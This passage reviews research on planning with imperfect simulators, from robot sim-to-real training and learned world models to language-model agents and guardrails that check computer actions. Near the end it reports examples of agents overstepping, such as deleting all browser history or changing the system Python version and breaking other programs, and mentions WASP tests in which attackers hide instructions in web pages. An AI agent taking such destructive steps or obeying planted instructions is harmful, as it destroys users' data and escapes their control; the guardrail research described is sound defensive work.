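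On real hardware, Muratore and colleagues compared BayRn with three other approaches: training in a single simulator, randomizing with a fixed distribution, and SimOpt, an earlier method that adjusts the simulators until their movements match recordings from the robot. They trained 20 policies with each method and ran each policy five times. The first task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Policies from a single simulator failed completely, while the other three methods each had a successful median result. Results with the fixed distribution varied much more. The second task was for a robot arm to swing a ball on a string into a cup. BayRn did better than the fixed distribution, and SimOpt could not be used because the robot recorded no observations during the task.

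The comparison probably favours BayRn somewhat. Each fixed distribution had randomly chosen means and variances, and an engineer might have chosen better ones by hand. Training on these distributions also used no real runs. Real trials are noisy, and choosing a distribution after five runs can favour a lucky one. This luck does not inflate the reported results, which come from separate runs of the finished policies.

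### When real data miss the change

Real trials reveal a simulator's errors only if they include the actions whose outcomes it mispredicts. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study an operator whose simulator was accurate when it was built but may since have become outdated. For example, a retailer might use a model of past demand to decide how much stock to order. If the retailer sells out, its records don't show whether a larger order would have sold too.

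In their simplest example there are two actions. The simulator correctly rates the first one higher at the start, so the operator always takes it. Its true reward stays the same, but the reward of the second rises by D in every period in which the operator takes the first. The operator never tries the second action, so updating the simulator with new records doesn't change the choice. Once the second action has been the better one for n periods, the best plan would have switched halfway through and gained about

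n/2 periods × an advantage of nD/2 per period = n²D/4

With D equal to 1, the operator has lost about 2,500 after 100 such periods and about 10,000 after 200.

Testing for a change of this kind leads to some loss even if nothing has changed. Suppose that each trial of the other action loses at least p in an unchanged world, and that a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real change 90% of the time. The records look the same with or without a change until the test tries the other action, so it must try that action at least once in at least 85% of runs. Its average loss in the unchanged world is therefore at least 0.85p.

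Parikh and colleagues propose limited experiments, which randomly assign other actions to some of the machines or shops for a fixed period. The operator first uses the simulator to predict each experiment's cost, and stays within a budget. The real cost may be higher if the simulator is wrong about the actions in the experiment.

They tested the idea in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, whose operator had a separate, outdated simulator. When unsold stock cost little, no strategy gained more than about 3% over following the outdated simulator. When unsold stock was expensive and demand rose at many machines in a way that ordinary records did not show, the median gain was 72% with limited experiments and 51% with regular updating from ordinary records. Two strategies that could try other actions on any machine at any time gained 50% and 35%.

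When demand had not changed and mistakes were expensive, experiments usually reduced the total reward by about 2% compared with regular updating. The first of the two unrestricted strategies did 87% to 96% worse than the original simulator's policy, and the second did 16% to 30% worse.

When many machines had changed and mistakes were expensive, picking experiments by their simulated gain did no better than picking them at random from the same list. In that setting, the simulator helped only to decide whether to experiment at all and to predict what the experiment would cost.

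## Remedies compared in one planner: the round-trip check for learned world models

Remedies are hard to compare across studies because each study has its own simulator, tasks and measure of success. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran several remedies on the same planner and problems. They also repaired the simulator itself, which shows how much a perfect remedy might achieve.

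The simulator is a *latent world model*. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, its features. A predictor then predicts the features that will follow from the current features and the planned actions. The goal is also an image, so the planner can score a plan by the squared distance between the predicted final features and the goal's features. This distance is the plan's predicted cost, and lower is better. The plan's true cost is the same distance, but calculated with the features of the image the agent actually ends up seeing.

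The planner uses the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM. It draws 300 sequences of actions from a normal distribution, scores them, and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. It then refits the distribution to those 30 and draws again. After 30 iterations, when it has scored 9,000 sequences, it returns the mean of the distribution as its plan. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the predictor advances one block at a time.

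On the Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. Tian and colleagues used DINO-WM, a published world model, and executed CEM's plan after every iteration on 148 problems. The share of problems solved peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose.

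Best-of-N draws all its candidates from the same proposer, but CEM draws each new set near the previous winners. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that such a search keeps returning to action sequences where the model's error is favourable. To measure the effect, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20.

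This share corresponds to the weight w in Smith and Winkler's adjustment. If the errors are independent of the true costs, the error variance rose from about a fifth of the true-cost variance to 1.3 times it. Shrinking every score by the same w would not change the ranking.

### Plans that work and then fail

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but its execution does not. The name comes from adversarial examples, images that someone has optimized until a classifier gives them a wrong label. The *adversarial rate* of a planner is

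(problems solved at some iteration but failed by the final plan) / (problems solved at some iteration)

On Wall, CEM had a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them (52%). Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, this failure rate ranged from 0% to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six.

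The rate can overstate how much a longer search hurts, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of 30 plans succeeds. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 152 of 200 problems, but no single iteration solved more than about 136, and its final plans solved 127. So some of the 25 losses probably come from borderline plans that work at one iteration and fail at the next.

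An agent can't easily detect an adversarial plan before executing it. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The distance from the predicted final features to the nearest training example did no better, at 0.47. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, the predicted final features were as close to the training data as a real image's would be, so a penalty on unfamiliar endings would have had little effect. Scores based on the size of the planned actions did somewhat better, at 0.61 and 0.63.

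### Reading the actions back

The *round-trip check* tests whether a plan's actions can be recovered from its predicted outcome. A second, much smaller network, called an inverse-dynamics model, takes the features before and after a step and estimates which actions led from one to the other. If the actions it estimates from the predicted features differ from the planned ones, the predictor has probably made a mistake.

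*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already added a penalty of this kind to the planning cost. It compares individual actions, which works if the states before and after determine the action. The models that Tian and colleagues studied predict only one state per block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state.

Suppose an agent moves along a line in steps of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. It ends up in the same place as if it had taken five steps of 1. A network given only the start and the end can't distinguish these two blocks of actions, and might output five steps of 1. Comparing the blocks action by action then gives a squared mismatch of 4² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 20, even if the predictor made no error. Both blocks sum to 5, so the mismatch between the sums is zero. On TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door, a network could predict the sum of a block almost perfectly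 (R² of 0.96) but predicted its individual actions no better than their average would (R² of −0.04).

The round-trip check therefore compares only the sums. Let sₜ be the sum of the planned actions in block t, and let gₜ be the sum that the second network reads back from the predicted features. Then

mismatch = average of ‖gₜ − sₜ‖² over the five blocks

penalized cost = predicted cost + β × (SD of predicted costs / SD of mismatches) × mismatch

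The planner computes both standard deviations (SD) over the candidates in the current iteration. With β = 1, one SD of extra mismatch counts as much as one SD of predicted cost. Tian and colleagues chose β from four values, using about 50 separate problems for each task. The check increased planning time by 0.2% on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

The penalty makes the planner prefer a working plan to an adversarial one if

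(penalty on the adversarial plan) − (penalty on the working plan) > (predicted cost of the working plan) − (predicted cost of the adversarial plan)

This requires much less than the theory of pessimism does, because the penalty needn't be as large as the model's error. But then the penalized cost doesn't bound the true cost, so the check can improve the choice of plan without showing how likely that plan is to work.

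### The remedies compared

These are the shares of problems that CEM's final plan solved without replanning. Tian and colleagues tested the ensemble and the corrected model only on Wall.

| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Clipping the actions | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Early stopping | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Ensemble penalty | 61% | – | – |
| Check on single actions | 64% | 71% | 78% |
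| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Model retrained on corrected data | 82% | – | – |

The last row reflects an error in the published data for Wall. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. The model learned both, so it predicts half the true change in position for each action. CEM's adversarial plans use actions that are too large because of this error. Retraining on corrected positions cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. In a smaller test on 50 problems, the same retraining reached 84% success with corrected positions and 42% with the original ones, so the gain came from the correction, not the extra training.

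Repairing the data works best, but someone has to find the error first, and the model's loss on held-out data looked normal despite it. The round-trip check achieved most of the same improvement without anyone needing to find the error. The remaining difference between it and the repaired model could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Clipping limits each action to the range found in the training data. It helps on Wall because many adversarial plans there use oversized actions. On Cube, only 3% of actions fall outside that range, and clipping did not lower the adversarial rate.

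Early stopping ends the search after a fixed number of iterations, chosen on separate problems. A rule that stopped each search at an iteration with a working plan would have solved 122 of the 148 Wall problems, or 82%. A fixed stopping point solves only 56% because CEM finds and loses working plans at different times on different problems. The planner can't use the predicted cost to decide when to stop, because that cost keeps falling whether CEM is finding a working plan or losing one.

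For the ensemble penalty, Tian and colleagues retrained the predictor four times and penalized disagreement among the four new predictors and the original. The penalty did better than early stopping but worse than the round-trip check (p = 0.002). The new predictors probably learned from the same wrong positions, in which case they would share the resulting error and the penalty would miss much of it.

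On Wall, the number of iterations affected success more than the number of candidates per iteration. Raising the candidates from 300 to 900 per iteration slightly increased plain CEM's success rate, to 45%, while doubling the iterations lowered it to 28%. With the round-trip check, the success rate rose from 76% to 78% with the extra candidates and fell to 65% with the extra iterations. On Cube, extra iterations did not lower the round-trip check's success rate.

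### When the check is worth using

Planners usually get more than one attempt. In *replanning*, the agent executes a plan, observes the result, and plans again from there. The new image shows where the agent really ended up, so the agent can correct for model error that no penalty would detect. With two plans per problem, CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems without the check and 89% with it. This protocol also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get much worse. The check still helped the first plan, raising its success rate from 54% to 66%. On Cube, the check raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

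Replanning helps only if the agent can recover from the first failure. An agent on the wrong side of a wall can try again, but a robot that has dropped a glass can't, so the figures without replanning are the relevant ones for the robot.

The benefit also varies between planners. This table shows all 13 combinations, again without replanning. LeWM and JEPA-WM are other published world models. MPPI is a planner similar to CEM, but it weights all its candidates by their scores instead of keeping the best 30.

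| World model, task and planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT, CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
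| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with a rate of 14% or more, and the gain was statistically significant in five. In the other six combinations, success fell in five and did not rise significantly in the sixth. Reacher gained little despite its high rate. Its actions are torques on the joints of an arm, and their effect over a block depends on more than their sum.

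Tian and colleagues therefore advise measuring the adversarial rate first, on about 50 problems. This means executing a plan after each of 30 iterations on every problem, or about 1,500 runs. These runs are easy when the real environment is a program, as it was here, but slow on a physical robot.

Search failures can also lower the success rate. Jia and colleagues call a failure a search failure if the model gives a known working plan a lower cost than any candidate they recorded from the planner. In their own tests on Wall, 19 of 25 failures were of this kind. This result and the finding that CEM abandons working plans can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The working plans that CEM abandoned had a higher predicted cost than the failing ones that replaced them, perhaps because they only just reached the goal. A more exact plan could have a lower cost than either. The world models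 may also differ, since CEM's adversarial rate on Wall is only 14% with JEPA-WM.

Better candidates help when the search is at fault. When Jia and colleagues added sequences from recorded demonstrations to CEM's final candidates on PushT, the number of problems solved with DINO-WM rose from 62 to 78 out of 96. On Metaworld, where the model's scores were at fault, averaging the most relevant demonstrations without using the model solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among them.

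### How independent the check is

The round-trip check is part of the objective that CEM minimizes, whereas a fresh evaluation plays no part in choosing the plan. The search therefore favours plans for which the second network's own mistakes make the mismatch too small. This is probably why the check's success on Wall fell when Tian and colleagues doubled the iterations. For the same reason, an agent can't treat a small mismatch in the final plan as independent evidence that the plan will work.

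The second network learns from the same recordings as the predictor and uses the same features. Suppose the recordings all come from a robot on a dry floor, but the floor is now wet and each action moves the robot half as far. The predictor would still predict the old distance, and the second network would correctly recover the planned actions from that prediction. The mismatch would be zero, but the robot would stop short of its goal. On Wall, the check could detect the problem because the oversized actions did not match the movement the model predicted.

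Other consistency checks are even less independent. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) predicts the end of a plan in two ways, once directly and once through an intermediate state, and can penalize the difference. Both predictions come from the same model, so the penalty misses any error that affects them equally. Another risk is that an inverse network and an encoder that learn together can adapt to each other and find shortcuts. *FICReg*, a method for training world models, addresses this risk by training the inverse network on real transitions, then freezing it and using it to judge the predictor. Tian and colleagues' second network also learns only from real transitions, and the world model stays fixed.

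A check that uses the same data as the model can still be useful if its task is easier than the model's. *Self-Improving World Models via Asymmetric Forward-Inverse Consistency* argues that predicting a detailed future state is often harder than verifying that the state is plausible and that the actions could lead to it. On Wall and Cube, the second network has at most 4.3% as many parameters as the predictor and trains in 4.5 to 15 minutes.

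### Training on the planner's own mistakes

An alternative is to make the model more accurate on the plans a search is likely to find. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this for gradient-based planning, which starts from one plan and repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost.

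*Online world modeling* takes the start and end of a recorded run and has the planner search for actions that lead from one to the other. It executes these actions in the real environment, trains the model on what happens, and repeats the process with other runs. Action sequences that the model had overrated thus become training examples with their true outcomes.

*Adversarial world modeling* needs no new runs. It makes small changes to the recorded features z and actions a, choosing the changes that most increase the prediction error, and trains the model f to predict the recorded next features z′ anyway:

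choose f to minimize the average of [ maximum over small δ and ε of ‖f(z + δ, a + ε) − z′‖² ]

This makes the predicted cost change more smoothly as the plan changes, so fewer small adjustments to the plan produce large false improvements.

Parthasarathy and colleagues started from DINO-WM and tested each version with gradient-based planning and with CEM. These are the success rates without replanning:

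| Task and planner | Original model | Online | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, gradient-based | 54% | 52% | 82% |
| PushT, CEM | 78% | 90% | 94% |
| PointMaze, gradient-based | 24% | 14% | 70% |
| PointMaze, CEM | 90% | 62% | 88% |
| Wall, gradient-based | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| Wall, CEM | 32% | 54% | 30% |

The paper's table lists 74% for CEM on Wall, the figure DINO-WM's developers reported, but Parthasarathy and colleagues could reproduce only 32%. Tian and colleagues reported 39%, which is close to the lower figure.

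Adversarial training helped gradient-based planning on every task. With replanning, it raised success from 76% to 92% on PushT, from 68% to 94% on PointMaze and from 80% to 94% on Wall. The results with CEM are less consistent. Online training collects the gradient-based planner's mistakes, and CEM may make different ones. On Wall, online training helped CEM but adversarial training did not. This may be because new runs can show the true effect of an action, while altered copies of old recordings keep the wrong positions.

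### Lower prediction error and better choices

Training a world model normally means reducing its prediction error, but this doesn't necessarily help a planner choose between plans. *AD-WM* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that ignores the actions and predicts that nothing will change. Its error is small if each step changes little, but it gives every plan the same score, so a planner can't use it to choose between them.

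A planner only compares candidates, so errors that differ between them matter most. Suppose two plans would end 1.0 and 1.2 metres from the goal. A model that adds a metre to both distances has a squared error of 1 on each plan, but the planner still chooses the better one. If a model instead predicts 1.15 and 1.05 metres, the planner chooses the worse plan, even though the squared error on each is only 0.0225. A shared error can also change the choice if it is large enough. If a model shifted both endpoints two metres toward the goal, they would appear 1.0 and 0.8 metres past it, and the worse plan would look better.

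Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate these two parts exactly. For a set of candidates with the same starting point,

average squared error = (squared error of the average prediction) + (average squared error of each candidate's difference from the average)

They tested four kinds of world model on four tasks, with 256 starting points per task and 300 candidates per starting point. The part of the error shared by all candidates was larger than the part that differed between them in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then corrected one part at a time using the real outcomes, which an agent would not have in advance. In six of the 14, correcting only the part that differed gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more prediction error. No combination clearly showed the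 opposite on either measure. But in a separate study with LeWM, where Min and colleagues executed the average of the chosen plans, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks.

On Cube, better predictions would hardly have helped, because the planner's cost, the distance between features, was a poor measure of success. Even when Min and colleagues computed the cost from the real outcomes, its ranking of the candidates had almost no correlation with how close the cube ended up to its target. In another test, they removed the part of LeWM's training that keeps its features from becoming nearly identical for all images. The prediction error fell to about a ten-thousandth of its former value, but success also fell on every task.

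*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers, not on the average prediction error. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, give a tighter version. Adding a constant to every predicted cost, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the planner's choice unchanged. So one can first adjust the predicted costs in this way to fit the true costs as closely as possible. If R is the largest gap that remains, then

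true cost of the chosen plan − true cost of the best plan ≤ 2R

Lu and colleagues trained several world models further, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error on their development problems fell in all 18, but the choice of plans improved significantly in only seven. In one combination on PushT, a 23% reduction in error closed half of the gap between choosing by predicted costs and choosing by true costs. On Cube, a reduction of the same size changed 80% of the choices without improving them on average. Across all 18, improvements in choice had a rank correlation of 0.82 with reductions in an average version of R and 0.61 with reductions in prediction error.

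Their remedy uses three separately trained versions of the model. It rescales each version's costs to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the candidates, then picks the candidate with the lowest

average cost over the three versions + standard deviation among the three versions

Averaging reduces the errors specific to each version, but not those that all three share. With replanning on PushT, LeWM succeeded 89.6% of the time with one retrained version and 92.0% with all three. A single version given three times as many candidates reached 89.3%, so the gain did not come from extra computation alone.

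## Language-model agents that simulate an action before taking it

CEM scores thousands of action sequences for every plan. Software agents built on language models consider far fewer, because each simulated action requires a call to a large model. Some draft a single action, use a language model to predict the result, and either take the action or draft another. With so few candidates, an agent is unlikely to pick one because its score is too high by chance, but it can still act on a wrong prediction.

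### One planning step in WorldEvolver

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, describe WorldEvolver, a system that gives an agent predictions and improves them without retraining any model. They tested it in two text-only environments. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores, and in ScienceWorld it does school science tasks, such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity. The same language model acts as both agent and simulator.

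At each step, the agent first drafts an action. WorldEvolver searches its record of earlier actions and retrieves the five with the most similar wording, along with their results. It gives these to the language model, with a list of rules it has learned, and asks what the agent would observe after the drafted action. It then calculates a confidence score from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens (words or parts of words) of its own prediction:

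confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The agent sees the prediction only if this score reaches a threshold, such as 0.9999. The agent then chooses its action again, whether or not it saw a prediction. If it switches to a different action, WorldEvolver queries the model for that action too, but uses the new prediction only for learning and doesn't show it to the agent before it acts. After the action, WorldEvolver records the real result and compares it with the prediction. If they differ in substance, the language model writes a rule to prevent similar mistakes, for instance that examining an object does not move it. Later observations raise or lower the rule's score, and WorldEvolver stops using rules whose score falls to zero.

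WorldEvolver's threshold applies pessimism only to predictions. It withholds an uncertain prediction without penalizing the action, so the agent chooses as if it had simulated nothing and will often go ahead with its draft action. MOReL instead gives a large negative reward to any step its models disagree about. An agent that has to avoid harm would need a further rule, such as asking a person whenever confidence is low.

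### What the predictions were worth

Zhang and colleagues ran two kinds of agent. ReAct writes down a thought before each action, and ReflAct writes down how its situation relates to its goal. These are the shares of tasks that the agents solved in at least one of five tries:

| Environment, agent and model | No simulator | Without the threshold | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct, Gemma-4-26B | 23.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
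| ALFWorld, ReflAct, Gemma-4-26B | 26.1% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| ScienceWorld, ReAct, Gemma-4-26B | 44.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| ScienceWorld, ReflAct, Gemma-4-26B | 42.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| ALFWorld, ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.7% |
| ALFWorld, ReflAct, GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| ScienceWorld, ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| ScienceWorld, ReflAct, GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

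The averages of the three columns are 45.2%, 44.7% and 47.5%. Without the threshold, the predictions did not improve the average, so the small overall gain depends on the threshold. Even the largest gain, on ScienceWorld with ReAct and Gemma, could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are 34% to 56% without a simulator and 42% to 62% with the threshold. Results over five tries also don't show early failures. On the first try, the same ScienceWorld agent improved from 28.9% to 36.7%, but the ReAct agent on ALFWorld fell from 22.4% to 19.4%.

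The system's memory made the predictions much more accurate. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, predictions exactly matched the real observation 0.4% of the time without memory, 2.7% with the rules alone, 34.7% with the retrieved examples alone and 51.6% with both. But accuracy had little effect on planning. When Zhang and colleagues wiped the memory before each recorded run, exact matches on ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. When they wiped it before each task in the planning tests, success fell by only about one point. A wrong prediction matters only if it changes the agent's action and the agent can't recover. In these tests, the agents changed their draft on 5% to 17% of the steps where they saw a prediction.

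Zhang and colleagues checked the calibration of the confidence score, and it was far too high. Average confidence was 0.99 on ALFWorld and 0.98 on ScienceWorld, while the predictions' average accuracy, measured by word overlap with the real observation, was 0.76 and 0.61. The score was better at ranking predictions. Of two predictions, the one with higher confidence was also more accurate 66% of the time on ALFWorld and 70% on ScienceWorld, compared with 50% for guessing. The score can therefore help to filter predictions, which is all Zhang and colleagues use it for, but it is too poorly calibrated for an agent to compare with a limit on risk.

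### Plans that succeed only inside the model

Some agents simulate whole plans inside a language model. In Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment, the success rate of plans made with GPT-6-Sol fell from 83.6% to 39.8% when the researchers replayed them in the real rules engine. Each plan started from one of 500 positions and covered ten phases of the game. It succeeded if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. The agent and its six opponents all followed DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players.

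The gap depended on whether the simulator received the other players' orders or had to guess their effects:

| Simulator | Orders hidden: in the model | Orders hidden: replayed | Orders given: in the model | Orders given: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
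| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |

With the orders given, most of the overestimation disappeared. GPT-6-Luna's success inside the model was so low partly because it often produced an invalid board, which counted as a failure. Even then, replayed plans did worse than the agent's 65.0% when playing directly in the engine. One likely reason is that a replayed plan can't respond to the real board. The agent chose each order for an imagined position, and orders that were illegal in the real one had no effect.

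Predicting the other players' orders is hard. In a test by Ni and colleagues, GPT-6-Sol predicted the correct order for 20.7% of units, slightly below the 22.6% from always picking each unit's most frequent order. DipNet predicted 45.9% correctly.

The agent ranked candidate sets of orders by the number of supply centres it would hold on the predicted next board, plus a tenth of a point for each surviving unit. Given ten candidates and the opponents' real orders, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 recorded transitions chose nearly as well as the engine. Without those orders, extra candidates brought almost no real gain, so considering fewer would barely worsen this agent's results and would reduce the overstatement in its scores.

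Ni and colleagues suggest that an agent plan for a range of possible moves by the other players instead of a single guess. The agent could simulate each candidate action against several sampled sets of opponents' orders and average the results, much as NEUBAY averages over models. This would help only if the samples resembled real opponents' orders.

The GPT-6 models also received the same prompts repeatedly, with the temperature set to zero. GPT-6-Sol predicted the same board changes every time for only 3 of 17 prompts, so part of its error varies from call to call and averaging might reduce it. The fine-tuned models gave the same answer every time for all 17, so calling them again would repeat their errors.

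### A better judge or more candidates

An agent with a weak simulator can't easily compensate by proposing more candidate actions. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate that a judge that picks the better of two candidates 61.5% of the time would need 907 candidates to match a judge that is right 79.4% of the time and has only eight to choose from.

The calculation assumes an idealized model in which scores and true values are normally distributed. If their correlation is ρ, then

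share of pairs ranked correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

average true value of the top-scoring candidate = ρM

where M is the average maximum of N standard normal draws, and true values are in standard deviations above the mean. An accuracy of 79.4% corresponds to ρ = 0.80. For eight candidates M is 1.42, so the judge's choice is 1.14 standard deviations above the mean on average. An accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to ρ = 0.35. To reach 1.14, M has to be 3.21, and that takes about 907 candidates.

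The two judges would then choose equally well, but the weaker one would overrate its choice far more. If each score is the true value plus independent noise, the better judge's score for its choice is too high by 0.65 standard deviations on average, and the weaker judge's by almost 8. The model also makes the weaker judge look better than it would in practice, because it leaves out the badly overrated candidates that make real best-of-N searches worse at large N.

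Lee and colleagues study agents that write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the best. A run can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to predict which program will do better. Lee and colleagues prove that such a prediction can't beat the best possible decision based on the same inputs, however long the model reasons, because it adds no new evidence. Only running a program does, and they count a trial on part of the data as a run. The theorem doesn't rule out that reasoning helps a real model, whose decisions may be far from the best possible.

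They also show that training a simulator to predict everything can lead an agent to choose worse actions. Suppose a program's log has one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries, each of which is 0 or 1. Program A succeeds 80% of the time, and its irrelevant entries are 1 only 10% of the time. Program B succeeds 30% of the time, and its irrelevant entries are 1 90% of the time. A simple model that fits a single rate to each program's whole log estimates 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so an agent that picks the higher estimate always chooses the worse program.

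Their alternative is a *world reward model* called ForeCritic, which learns from real runs to predict the winner directly. After training on 5,000 pairs of programs, it picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, while general-purpose language models scored between 53% and 62%. The new pairs could include programs ForeCritic had seen in training, and its accuracy was 71.5% when both programs were new to it. All the tasks had appeared in training, so its accuracy on new kinds of task may be lower still.

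ForeCritic made three existing agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster. It raised one agent's average score from 0.527 to 0.607 and left the other two within 0.01 of their original scores. A different selector, which was right on only 56% of pairs, lowered the final scores of all three.

### Correcting the predictor with real outcomes

A predictor that starts out accurate can become unreliable as an agent learns to propose actions the predictor rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing every suggestion would have taken too much compute. They estimated that a typical training process needs 25,600 evaluations at 45 GPU-hours each, or about 1.15 million GPU-hours. They therefore used a second language model, given records of 100 real experiments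 in its prompt, to predict the gain from each suggestion.

At intervals, their method carries out the current suggestions that the predictor rates highest and adds the measured gains to the records. This concentrates real tests where selection is most likely to pick out the predictor's errors. If the predictor badly overrates one suggestion in a hundred and ranks these at the top, testing 20 suggestions at random would miss all the overrated ones 82% of the time, while testing the top 20 would find them at once. But the method never tests a good suggestion that the predictor rates too low to reach the top, like the untried action in Parikh and colleagues' example.

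Lin and colleagues report that these corrections reduced the overestimation and mostly preserved the predictor's ability to rank suggestions. With a fixed set of records, the predictor's ranking eventually became worse than random.

On new tasks with ordinary language models, the trained model's suggestions reduced the target model's loss by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 6.2 for GPT-6-Sol with 300 real records in its prompt. But the trained model won only 51.7% of direct comparisons with GPT-6-Sol, and 39% of its suggestions increased the loss, compared with 30% of GPT-6-Sol's. That error rate is acceptable for experiments that can be discarded, but not for actions that could do lasting damage.

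### Predicting harm before a computer action

A *guardrail* is a separate check that reviews an agent's action before the agent takes it. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built one that uses a language model to predict the action's consequences. In their example, an agent gets one project running by changing the computer's main Python version, but the change later breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

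SafePred's model receives the proposed action, a text description of the screen, the task, the recent steps and a list of safety policies. It describes in words what would change on the screen immediately and how the action would affect the task later, without simulating the later steps one by one. It then lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns that list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

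Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with various risks, and on WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages. GPT-4o was the agent and proposed one candidate action per step, while Qwen3-Max made SafePred's predictions. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail, checks actions against policies without predicting their consequences.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed |
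|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The results depended on which model made the predictions. Chen and colleagues tested six models on OS-Harm. With the best two, the agent followed the policies in 98% or 99% of tasks and completed 35% or 38%. With the other four, it followed them in 92% to 94% and completed 19% to 24%, about the same as with no guardrail. The smaller models often classified reasonable exploration as risky. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 1,500 predictions by larger models improved its safety results, but those predictions came from OS-Harm, so the test doesn't show how well the model would do elsewhere.

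The evidence that SafePred helps with delayed harm is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper lists a completion rate of 35.0% for tasks with long-term risks, but that is the rate for all of OS-Harm. Its other figures imply that 44 tasks had long-term risks, of which the agent completed 11 with SafePred and 10 without any guardrail. The agent followed the policies in all 44 tasks with SafePred and in 41 without a guardrail. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the policies, and it could have overlooked the same risks as SafePred.

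Prediction may account for only part of the improvement. When each guardrail labeled individual WASP actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. The explanations and revised plans that SafePred gives the agent may matter more than better detection.

### Good judgments of single actions, little change in outcomes

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested whether a guardrail that judges single actions well also makes whole tasks safer. They added a hazard to the environment of ordinary computer tasks without changing the instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history the agent should keep. Deleting everything completes the task but destroys data the user did not mention.

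The guardrails received the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and did not simulate the action's outcome. The strongest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified 79.9% of 324 actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and caught about 70% of the unsafe ones. All the guardrails did much worse on actions from the tasks with added hazards.
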